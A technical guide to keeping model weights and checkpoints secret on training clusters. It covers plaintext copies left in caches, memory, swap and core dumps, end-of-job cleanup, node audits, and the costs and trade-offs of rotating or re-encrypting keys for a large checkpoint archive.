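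JuiceFS, a filesystem that keeps its data in an object store, can encrypt each block with AES-256-GCM before uploading it. However, JuiceFS's *Data Encryption* warns that the local cache is not encrypted and suggests putting it on an encrypted filesystem or block device. In JuiceFS's cloud service, clients can also share their caches, and JuiceFS warns that the data they exchange is unencrypted.

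IBM Storage Scale has a safer default. *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device*, written for an older version, explains that the software decrypts files into memory but doesn't copy the plaintext to a local cache drive, because someone could remove the drive and read the data elsewhere. An administrator can override this, for example when the drive encrypts its own contents. Storage Scale then can't guarantee secure deletion, because it doesn't control the drive's key.

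For other caching software, such as Alluxio, it is safest to assume that cached files are plaintext unless a test on the operator's own nodes shows otherwise.

Download tools create similar copies. Hugging Face's Python library keeps downloaded models in a hidden folder in the user's home directory by default, so later jobs don't have to download them again. Each model's folder contains links to data files stored elsewhere in the cache, so deleting a link leaves the data behind. If the home directory is on a shared filesystem, every node that mounts it may be able to read the model.

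### Checkpoints kept in memory for fast recovery

Asynchronous checkpointing leaves a copy of the training state in host memory until the background write finishes. *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind at Facebook that paused training of recommendation models for less than 0.4 percent of the time.

Other systems keep the latest checkpoint in memory, either after or instead of writing it to storage, so that a failed run can restart without reading from shared storage. Sun and colleagues cite a report that large training runs can fail as often as every 45 minutes, which makes fast restarts valuable. A node loses its memory when it fails, so these systems also need to place a copy on another node.

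If each node in the example cluster keeps its own share of the checkpoint and one neighbour's, it holds 27.3 GB of checkpoint data. This doubles to 54.7 GB while the system collects a new checkpoint, because it can't discard the old one until the new one is complete. Storing the neighbour's share also means that an intruder with access to one node's memory could read two shares of the model instead of one. That is only 0.2 percent of the checkpoint in the example, but it would be half in a job on four nodes.

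Encrypting files when they are saved doesn't protect these copies, because the software makes them before the save or separately from it. The sending node can encrypt the neighbour's copy before sending it, which takes one core only about 3 seconds. But the copy is needed when the sending node fails, so the key must also be stored elsewhere, such as in the KMS, or the copy will be unreadable.

Because these copies have to survive a crash of the training program, a separate process or a shared-memory file usually holds them. Stopping the program therefore doesn't remove them, so the clean-up at the end of a job has to delete them as well as any checkpoints on local drives.

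### Who can read a leftover copy

The next job on the node can read a leftover file if it runs under the same user account or if the file's permissions allow it. File permissions therefore don't protect leftover files on clusters that run every job under one service account. fscrypt doesn't change this, because once someone has loaded the key, other users on the node can read any file its permissions allow. The kernel developers argue that an extra check tied to the key would add little, since the same kernel that enforces file permissions would enforce it.

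Linux clears each page of memory before giving it to a new program, so the next job can't find old weights in the memory it receives. Reading freed memory requires root access, a kernel flaw or a physical attack.

Containers on a node share one kernel and one page cache, but a program in a container can read a cached file only if it can open that file. The usual mistakes are to give several containers the same cache directory or shared memory. Each container normally has its own shared memory, but operators often turn this separation off for PyTorch because its data-loading processes use shared memory to pass batches to the training process.

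Root can read the files, shared memory, swap and the memory of running processes. Someone who removes a drive can read any unencrypted cache, swap area or core dump on it. Chromium's *Protecting Cached User Data* points out that file permissions protect data only while the operating system that enforces them is running. Mounting the drive on another computer bypasses the permissions.

### Keeping plaintext off the local drive

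The most effective remedy is to cache ciphertext by placing the cache between storage and the decryption step. Application-level encryption does this automatically. For example, if a file used the format by Zhu and colleagues, Mountpoint's cache would hold the same ciphertext as the bucket.

Software with separate caching and decryption layers can achieve the same result if the operator puts the cache beneath the decryption layer. In *VFS encrypted cache*, a thread on the forum for the file-transfer tool rclone, a user noticed that the cache stored decrypted files and asked about using two mounts instead, one to cache the encrypted files and another on top to decrypt them. With this order, the cache on the drive should hold only ciphertext, although the page cache may still hold plaintext from the upper mount.

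Nodes that cache ciphertext have to decrypt it again on every pass through the training data, but this takes little processor time. At 5 GB/s per core, one pass through the example's 30 TB dataset takes 6,000 seconds of processor time, or about 6 seconds per node. Caching ciphertext does not keep plaintext out of process memory, shared memory, swap or core dumps.

If the cache has to hold plaintext, the operator can put it on a drive encrypted with a random key. Each time the node starts, dm-crypt generates the key, keeps it only in memory and creates an empty filesystem on the encrypted drive, so nobody has to store or back up the key. After a restart, the old contents are unreadable, including any copies in a solid-state drive's spare areas.

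Encrypting the local drive with a key that lasts until the node restarts protects the data from someone who removes the drive, but not from the next job, because a node may run for months without restarting. It is better to create a new encrypted volume for each job and close it when the job ends, which erases the key from the kernel's memory. Local checkpoints that must survive a restart need a separate volume with a key from the KMS.

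Cloud providers do something similar, but not always at restart. AWS encrypts the NVMe drives built into its servers and destroys the keys when the customer stops or terminates the virtual machine. The keys and data survive an ordinary reboot. Google encrypts its Local SSDs automatically and doesn't let customers supply their own keys. As with self-encrypting drives, any program that can open the cached files still gets plaintext. A cache on a network disk may outlive the virtual machine, and any snapshot of that disk will include the cache.

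Another option is direct I/O, in which a program reads from the drive into its own memory without using the page cache. This doesn't remove the copy on the drive or the one in the program's memory, and it doesn't work for memory-mapped files.

Direct I/O can also fail silently with fscrypt. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it works only if the file uses inline encryption, in which the storage hardware or a software substitute encrypts data on its way to the drive. The position, length and memory addresses of each request must also be multiples of the filesystem's block size. If any condition isn't met, the kernel uses the page cache without returning an error.

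### Cleaning up when a job ends

A clean-up script should run after every job, including jobs that crashed or that the scheduler killed. The order matters because the kernel can't lock or evict files that a process is still using:

1. Stop every process that belongs to the job, including background processes that hold in-memory checkpoints.
2. Delete the job's cache directories, downloaded models, temporary files and shared-memory files.
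3. Run the "sync" command, which writes any remaining changes to the drives.
4. Remove the job's fscrypt keys and check that the kernel has locked all the files.
5. Unmount the job's filesystems, which also removes their pages from the page cache, and close its dm-crypt volumes.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. When a program calls the kernel to remove an fscrypt key, the kernel erases the master key and tries to lock every file the key had opened. Files still in use stay readable, but the kernel reports success and sets a separate flag to show that some files were busy. The script has to check this flag, find the process using the files and repeat the call.

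If two users loaded the same key, it stays loaded until both have removed it or root removes it for everyone. The kernel can't erase copies of the key in other programs' memory. According to an older edition of the Linux kernel documentation, on kernels as old as Linux 5.1, recently used files stayed readable after the key was gone, until someone unmounted the filesystem or emptied the kernel's caches.

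If the script can't unmount a filesystem, root can empty the caches by writing a number to /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches. Sysctl Explorer's *drop_caches* explains that 1 frees the page cache, 2 frees cached information about files and directories, and 3 frees both. This doesn't free data that hasn't been written to the drive, so the script should run "sync" first. It also doesn't free shared-memory files, because they have no other copy to reload from.

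Emptying the page cache forces every job on the node to read its data from storage again. Morton's *drop-pagecache*, the change that added the command to Linux, describes it as a debugging feature for getting consistent benchmark results. Emptying the cache also doesn't lock an open dm-crypt volume, so the next program to read the file brings the plaintext back into the cache.

### Swap, dumps and freed memory

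Swap can contain decrypted weights and the data key that decrypts the stored file. The simplest solution is to turn swap off, which many clusters already do for performance. Without swap, a job that runs out of memory fails instead of slowing down. An operator who needs swap can encrypt it under a new random key at each boot, although root can still read it while the node is running. A program can also lock the memory that holds its keys so that the kernel never moves it to swap, but this doesn't keep the keys out of a core dump.

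Core dumps need their own setting because they can contain decrypted weights and keys. Many Linux systems compress each dump and store it in /var/lib/systemd/coredump, which is often on the unencrypted system drive. The operator can turn dumps off for jobs that handle weights. If developers need dumps, the program can mark the memory that holds weights and keys so that the kernel leaves it out, and the operator can store the dumps on an encrypted volume.

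A kernel crash can also produce a dump. Operators usually configure kernel dumps to leave out file contents and program memory, but the dumps may still contain the keys that dm-crypt and fscrypt were using. An unencrypted dump on the same drive as an encrypted cache could therefore expose the cache.

Even after these steps, fragments of plaintext can remain in freed memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel frees cached file contents without wiping them, even when it removes the key. Starting Linux with the option "init_on_free=1" makes the kernel clear memory as soon as it frees it. This slows the node somewhat, because the kernel has to overwrite every page that any program releases. If one core can clear 10 GB per second, clearing the 500 GB from the evaluation job would take 50 seconds, or about 6 seconds if eight processes release their memory in parallel.

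This option can't clear memory that is still in use, such as a forgotten shared-memory file. It is the least urgent of these measures, because an attacker who can read freed memory can usually also read the next job's weights. It helps most when a node passes from a sensitive project to a less trusted team.

### Auditing a node

An operator can check the whole arrangement by loading a fake model that contains a recognisable marker, then searching the node for it:

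1. **Make the test file on another machine.** Choose 32 random bytes as the marker and build a file in the same format as the real weights, with the marker and a page number in every 4,096 bytes of tensor data. The markers shouldn't cross the boundaries between these 4 KiB pages, because neighbouring parts of a file may be far apart in memory. A 10 GB file has room for about 2.4 million markers.
2. **Store it like real weights.** Use the same encryption, bucket or filesystem, and access rules. Delete any plaintext original that the node could reach.
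3. **Test the search itself.** Write an unencrypted sample with a different marker to the drive and another to shared memory, and confirm that the search finds both. The search program should store each marker in a disguised form, for example with every bit inverted, or it will find itself in memory.
4. **Run realistic jobs.** Let one job finish normally, kill another while it is loading the file, and make a third crash. If swap is on, run a fourth with too little memory. Include the save and recovery software that real training jobs use.
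5. **Look as the next user would.** After the clean-up script has run, start a new container under another ordinary account and search every directory it can read, including shared memory.
6. **Look as root.** Search all files, the swap area and any core dumps, after decompressing the dumps. Then capture the node's whole memory and search that too. The usual kernel crash dump won't do, because it leaves out the pages most likely to contain the marker.
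7. **Look as a thief would.** Shut the node down, attach its drives to another computer and search every sector without unlocking anything.
8. **Check the neighbours.** Repeat the searches on any other node that could have received a recovery copy or shares a cache.

The page numbers show how much of the file remains. A few scattered pages in the memory image probably come from freed memory, while a long unbroken sequence on the drive suggests a cache or a temporary file. If the marker is found only in a running job's own memory, the node is working as intended.

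The search can miss copies that software has changed. If the loader converts the weights to another number format, the marker changes too, so the operator should also search for the converted version. The operator also has to decompress compressed caches before searching them. Normal reads can't reach the spare areas of a solid-state drive, so the search can miss copies there. A node that passes the audit can fail later if a software update turns on a new cache, so the operator should run the audit before putting each new system image into use.

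## Rotating keys and re-encrypting a checkpoint archive

If an audit finds a data key in an old core dump, deleting the dump isn't enough, because someone may already have copied the key. The operator then has to replace the key, which people usually call rotation. But they use that word for three different operations:

- **Using a new key for new data.** Existing files stay as they are. This limits how much data a later leak can expose.
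- **Rewrapping old data keys under a new wrapping key.** This helps if someone has gained access to the old wrapping key but hasn't used it yet.
- **Re-encrypting old data under new data keys.** This helps if a data key has leaked but the thief hasn't yet copied the files.

The table shows what each operation can still protect after a leak, assuming that the attacker can't use the new keys.

| What the attacker has | New key for new data | Rewrapping | Re-encryption |
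|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the wrapping key, but no copies of anything | New data | Old data | Old data |
| The wrapping key and copies of the wrapped data keys | New data | Nothing | Old data |
| A data key | New data | Nothing | Old data |
| A data key and the files it decrypts | New data | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plaintext | New data | Nothing | Nothing |

Once a thief has copied a checkpoint and its key, nothing can make that copy unreadable. Rewrapping also fails if the attacker can reach a backup that holds an old wrapped key, and re-encryption fails if the attacker can reach one that holds an old copy of the file.

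### What each layer allows

Most layers have a quick operation that changes who can open the data and a slow one that replaces the data key.

| Layer | Quick change, same data key | How to get a new data key |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | Set a new password | Copy the data elsewhere, replace the internal key, copy it back |
| LUKS2 | Change the passphrase | Re-encrypt the disk, even while it is in use |
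| ZFS | Change the user key | Copy the data to a new dataset |
| IBM Storage Scale | Rewrap the file keys | Copy the files |
| CryptoTensors | Rewrap the tensor keys in the header | Save the file again |
| Amazon S3 with SSE-KMS | Rewrap the object's data key | Copy the object over itself |

Replacing the internal key on a self-encrypting drive destroys the data. But if the storage system keeps spare copies, the operator can erase one drive at a time and let the system rebuild its contents. At 250 MB per second, each of the example archive's 500 drives would take 22 hours to refill. Refilling all 500 one at a time would take 463 days, or 46 days if done ten at a time.

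LUKS2 can re-encrypt a disk without copying the data elsewhere. The command "cryptsetup reencrypt" works through the disk section by section while the filesystem stays available, and it can resume after a crash. The older LUKS1 format, which Ceph uses, can only be re-encrypted while the disk is closed, so it is usually easier to wipe one Ceph disk at a time and let the cluster rebuild it.

The ZFS manual warns that changing the user key may not protect even new data, because ZFS keeps using the same master key. The old wrapped master key can also stay on the drives for an unknown length of time. If an attacker has the old user key and recovers that wrapped key, the operator needs a new dataset with a new master key. A raw "zfs send" is not enough, because it copies the existing ciphertext and its key.

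The format by Zhu and colleagues stores the wrapped keys in the signed header, so rewrapping them means signing the header again. On a filesystem, a program can overwrite just the header if its length stays the same. S3 objects can't be edited in place, so the operator has to create a new object even though the tensors haven't changed. Keeping the wrapped keys in a small separate file avoids replacing the checkpoint object.

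### What rotating a KMS key does

In AWS's KMS, automatic rotation affects only new data. It gives a wrapping key new key material (the secret bytes used for encryption) but keeps the key's name and permissions. Once the customer turns it on, rotation happens every 365 days by default. The KMS wraps new data keys with the new material and keeps the old material to unwrap existing ones. Existing AWS virtual disks and snapshots stay under the old material. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key".

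Rotation doesn't stop a thief with stolen credentials either, because it leaves permissions unchanged. A stolen role that could unwrap data keys before the rotation can still do so afterwards. The operator has to remove the role's access.

If AWS generated the key material, the customer can't delete an old version separately, because AWS KMS keeps every version until the customer deletes the whole key. To retire old material, the customer has to create a second KMS key, move the existing objects to it and then delete the first key. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* warns customers to keep the original key enabled for as long as any data depends on it.

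### Amazon's UpdateObjectEncryption

Moving an S3 object to a different KMS key meant copying the object until 29 January 2026, when AWS introduced UpdateObjectEncryption, which changes the key "without any data movement" (AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026)). S3 encrypts the object's existing data key under the new KMS key without re-encrypting the object's data.

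AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* says that changing an object's encryption usually takes milliseconds, whatever the object's size. S3 doesn't have to restore objects from its archive storage classes first, and their checksums and modification dates stay the same. The operation can also move objects from SSE-S3 to SSE-KMS, or turn on Bucket Keys for existing objects without copying them. One batch job can process up to 20 billion objects, according to AWS's *Update object encryption*.

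Several kinds of object need separate treatment:

- **Other types of encryption.** The operation rejects unencrypted objects, SSE-C objects and objects with AWS's two-layer encryption. It also can't move an object back to SSE-S3.
- **Locked objects.** S3 Object Lock prevents anyone from changing or deleting an object for a set period. The operator can remove a legal hold or a lock in "governance" mode first, but has to wait for a "compliance" lock to expire.
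- **Old versions.** If a bucket keeps earlier versions of its objects, a request changes only the current one unless it names another.
- **Replicas.** The change doesn't carry over to copies in other buckets, so each copy needs its own request.
- **Some storage products.** AWS's *UpdateObjectEncryption* excludes directory buckets, a type built for fast access, and S3 on Outposts, which runs on the customer's own premises.

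An operator who locks checkpoint backups in compliance mode to protect them from ransomware has to keep the old KMS key until the locks expire, because deleting it earlier would make the backups unreadable.

An attacker with enough permissions could also use the operation to quickly rewrap a whole archive under a new KMS key and then schedule that key for deletion. By default, S3 accepts only customer-managed keys from the bucket owner's account, and AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key. The owner therefore has some time to notice, but most roles shouldn't have permission to use the operation.

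### Existing objects at Google and Microsoft

After a key rotation, Google Cloud Storage encrypts new objects with the new key version and leaves existing objects encrypted with their original version. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* lists the same behaviour for Filestore, Google's managed file service, while some other services, such as the Firestore database, automatically rewrap existing data keys.

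Customers have to rewrite an existing object to move it to another key. Google Cloud offers batch jobs that can do this for billions of objects. Unlike AWS, Google lets customers destroy one version of a key and keep the rest. Destroying a version makes every object encrypted under it permanently unreadable, and Google blocks the destruction while a locked object still depends on that version.

Microsoft's Azure Storage uses the customer's key to wrap a root key for the whole storage account. When the customer changes the key, Azure rewraps the root key, so the operator doesn't need to take a separate step for existing objects. However, models in the same account share a wrapping key unless the operator sets up separate encryption scopes.

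### Time and cost for a 10 PB archive

If the system can read and write at the given speed at the same time, re-encrypting the example archive takes:

| Read speed and write speed, each | Time to re-encrypt 10 PB |
|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 28 hours |
| 10 GB/s | 11.6 days |
| 1 GB/s | 116 days |

The example archive can't reach the top speed because its 500 drives, at 250 MB per second each, can transfer only 125 GB per second in total, shared between reading and writing. Even with no other traffic, re-encryption couldn't exceed 62.5 GB per second and would take at least 44 hours. The processors would hardly limit it, since decrypting and encrypting 10 PB at 5 GB per second per core takes about 1,100 core-hours, which 25 cores could complete in the same 44 hours.

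Rewrapping time depends on the number of keys, not the amount of data. At 1,000 objects per second, rewrapping 10 million objects takes 2.8 hours. If the archive stores each node's share of a checkpoint as a separate object, it has about 731,000 objects, and rewrapping them takes 12 minutes.

The difference in cost is even larger. The table uses AWS's 2025 list prices for Northern Virginia, which an operator should check before budgeting. The figures are for an operator who keeps the archive in S3 Glacier Deep Archive, AWS's cheapest storage class, and restores 1 PB at a time.

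| Item | List price | Cost for the example archive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewrapping:** update requests | $0.005 per 1,000 | $4 |
| **Re-encryption:** bulk retrieval | $0.0025 per GB | $25,000 |
| **Re-encryption:** restored copies, kept for three days | $0.021 per GB per month | $21,000 |
| **Re-encryption:** old objects, kept for one more month | $0.00099 per GB per month | $9,900 |

Rewrapping costs about $10, including KMS and batch fees, while re-encryption costs about $56,000. Request fees add only about $100 to re-encryption if the software copies each object in 1 GB parts. Deleting an object before it is 180 days old costs extra because AWS charges for the remaining days.

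S3's standard storage class has no retrieval fee, but keeping a second copy of all 10 PB there for a month would cost $210,000. Re-encrypting 1 PB at a time and deleting each old batch after a week would reduce this to $49,000. Google's Archive class counts rewriting an object as retrieving it, so at the 2025 price of $0.05 per GB, retrieval alone would cost $500,000.

### How to migrate an archive

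If the migration follows a leak, the operator should first block the stolen credentials and stop encrypting with the compromised key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of NIST's general guidance on keys, still allows decryption with such a key under controlled conditions, which the migration needs. It also advises telling only the people affected, so that others don't learn of the leak and exploit it.

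The migration then goes as follows:

1. **Switch new writes to the new key.** Change the default key of every bucket or directory, and any program that names the old key. Doing this before the inventory keeps new files under the old key from appearing after the list is complete.
2. **Make an inventory.** List every file, earlier version, replica, snapshot and offline backup, and the key that each one depends on. S3's batch tool can list objects by KMS key. AWS recommends also filtering by name or date, because searching by key alone is slow.
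3. **Delete what nobody needs.** If the operator keeps one checkpoint in ten, the archive shrinks to about 1 PB and re-encryption at 10 GB per second takes 28 hours instead of 11.6 days.
4. **Rewrite the most valuable files first.** At 10 GB per second, the 2 TB weights file takes just over three minutes. The newest checkpoints come next, at 23 minutes each.
5. **Verify every file.** Re-encryption changes the ciphertext, so the operator has to compare hashes of the decrypted contents. A machine that can use only the new key should also load a few complete checkpoints.
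6. **Remove the old copies.** In a bucket that keeps versions, the old ciphertext remains after an overwrite. The operator has to delete it there and in every replica and backup, because a thief with the old key can still read those copies.
7. **Disable the old key, wait, and then delete it.** Disabling a key is reversible, so any forgotten file causes an error instead of a permanent loss. Google Cloud recommends watching the logs for such failures. The wait should be long enough to include rare jobs, such as a quarterly restore test.

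Steps 4 to 6 are simpler for a migration that only rewraps keys, because there are no new files to compare. The operator still has to update earlier versions and replicas and remove old wrapped keys from backups.

An on-premises system may not have tools for re-encrypting an archive. Google Distributed Cloud, for example, runs in customers' own data centres. If a key for its storage is compromised, Google tells customers to create new default keys, download and re-upload every object, and delete the old ones. The machine that does this handles the whole archive as plaintext, so it needs the same protection as a compute node that is using the weights.

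### Deleting checkpoints by destroying keys

An operator can also delete a checkpoint by destroying its key. This is useful when copies are on tapes, in other regions or with a backup company, because one action makes them all unreadable. The same conditions apply as for erasing a drive this way. Usually the hardest to meet is making sure no other copy of the key survives.

If every checkpoint has its own data key, the operator can delete a checkpoint by destroying its 60-byte wrapped key. But careful operators back up wrapped keys, so they would also have to find and delete every backup. It is easier to destroy a wrapping key that the KMS never releases. That deletes every checkpoint under the wrapping key, so the operator has to group checkpoints by expiry date. For example, checkpoints due for deletion in June could share one wrapping key, while the final weights use another.

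Rewrapping can undermine deletion by key destruction. Suppose an operator rewraps a checkpoint's data key under a new wrapping key but leaves the old one active. Destroying only the new wrapping key doesn't delete the checkpoint, because anyone with access to the old wrapping key and a backup of the data key wrapped under it can still open the checkpoint. The operator has to destroy both wrapping keys.

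Destroying a key doesn't free space or stop storage charges, so the operator should still delete the ciphertext wherever possible. It also doesn't affect a data key that a program has already unwrapped and saved.

### How long to use a key

NIST's guidance on stored data is moving away from fixed dates. The recommendations Hibbard summarised in 2023 allow a key to encrypt modest amounts of data for up to two years, and to decrypt it for up to three years after that. If a key encrypts a large volume of data in a short time, they suggest changing it after a day or a week.

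Barker and Barker's draft limits a data key for stored files by the amount of data it encrypts, for example to no more than one file or disk sector. The key can decrypt that data for as long as the data has to remain available or secret. They limit a wrapping key in storage by the number of data keys it wraps, but don't give a figure. The comment period ended in February 2026, and in May NIST's *Key Management* page still listed the previous edition alongside the draft.

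Giving each checkpoint in the example archive its own data key comes close to the draft's advice, although each key then covers 1,024 files. Following the draft's example exactly, with one key per file, would take about 731,000 data keys. Their wrapped copies would total only 44 MB, so storage space is no reason to share keys. Each key would stop encrypting once its file was complete, and no schedule would require re-encrypting the file later.

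The reason to re-encrypt anyway is that an operator may not know a key has leaked. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind, and a key used for years has had more chances to leak. If a thief took a data key last year but hasn't yet reached the archive, re-encrypting it this year would make the stolen key useless.

But re-encryption creates its own risks. Normally, a job in the example cluster can unwrap the keys of only one model or checkpoint. A program that re-encrypts the archive needs all 714 checkpoint keys and handles 10 PB of plaintext, so an intruder on that machine could take far more than one on an ordinary node. A software fault could also damage the re-encrypted copies just before the operator deletes the originals. Barker and Barker also warn that changing keys often can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute them by hand. Rewrapping inside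 a KMS is much safer, because neither the data keys nor the files leave the service in readable form.

AWS argues that its KMS already removes most of the risks that rotation is meant to reduce, and says regulations and contracts are typical reasons to rotate. AWS has an interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound for wrapping keys that never leave the service. It doesn't apply to data keys that compute nodes handle directly, as in CryptoTensors and Tensorizer, because a core dump or an intruder can expose them.

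For most archives, routine re-encryption isn't worth the effort and risk. Using a new data key for every file and changing the wrapping keys regularly gives most of the benefit. In a busy archive, old keys also go out of use as new checkpoints replace old ones. An archive that saves a checkpoint every 40 minutes and keeps only the latest 714 replaces all its contents in 20 days, much sooner than re-encryption at 1 GB per second would finish.

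Re-encrypting long-lived files takes the least extra work when the operator has to move them anyway. Hibbard reports that many organisations do it when they replace their storage hardware, about every three years, and suggests considering re-encryption in place if the hardware will last longer. A leaked data key, a weakness in the cipher or a key that covers too much data is a reason to start sooner. Even then, the operator can begin with the files that depend on the affected key, which means re-encrypting 14 TB if each checkpoint has its own key.
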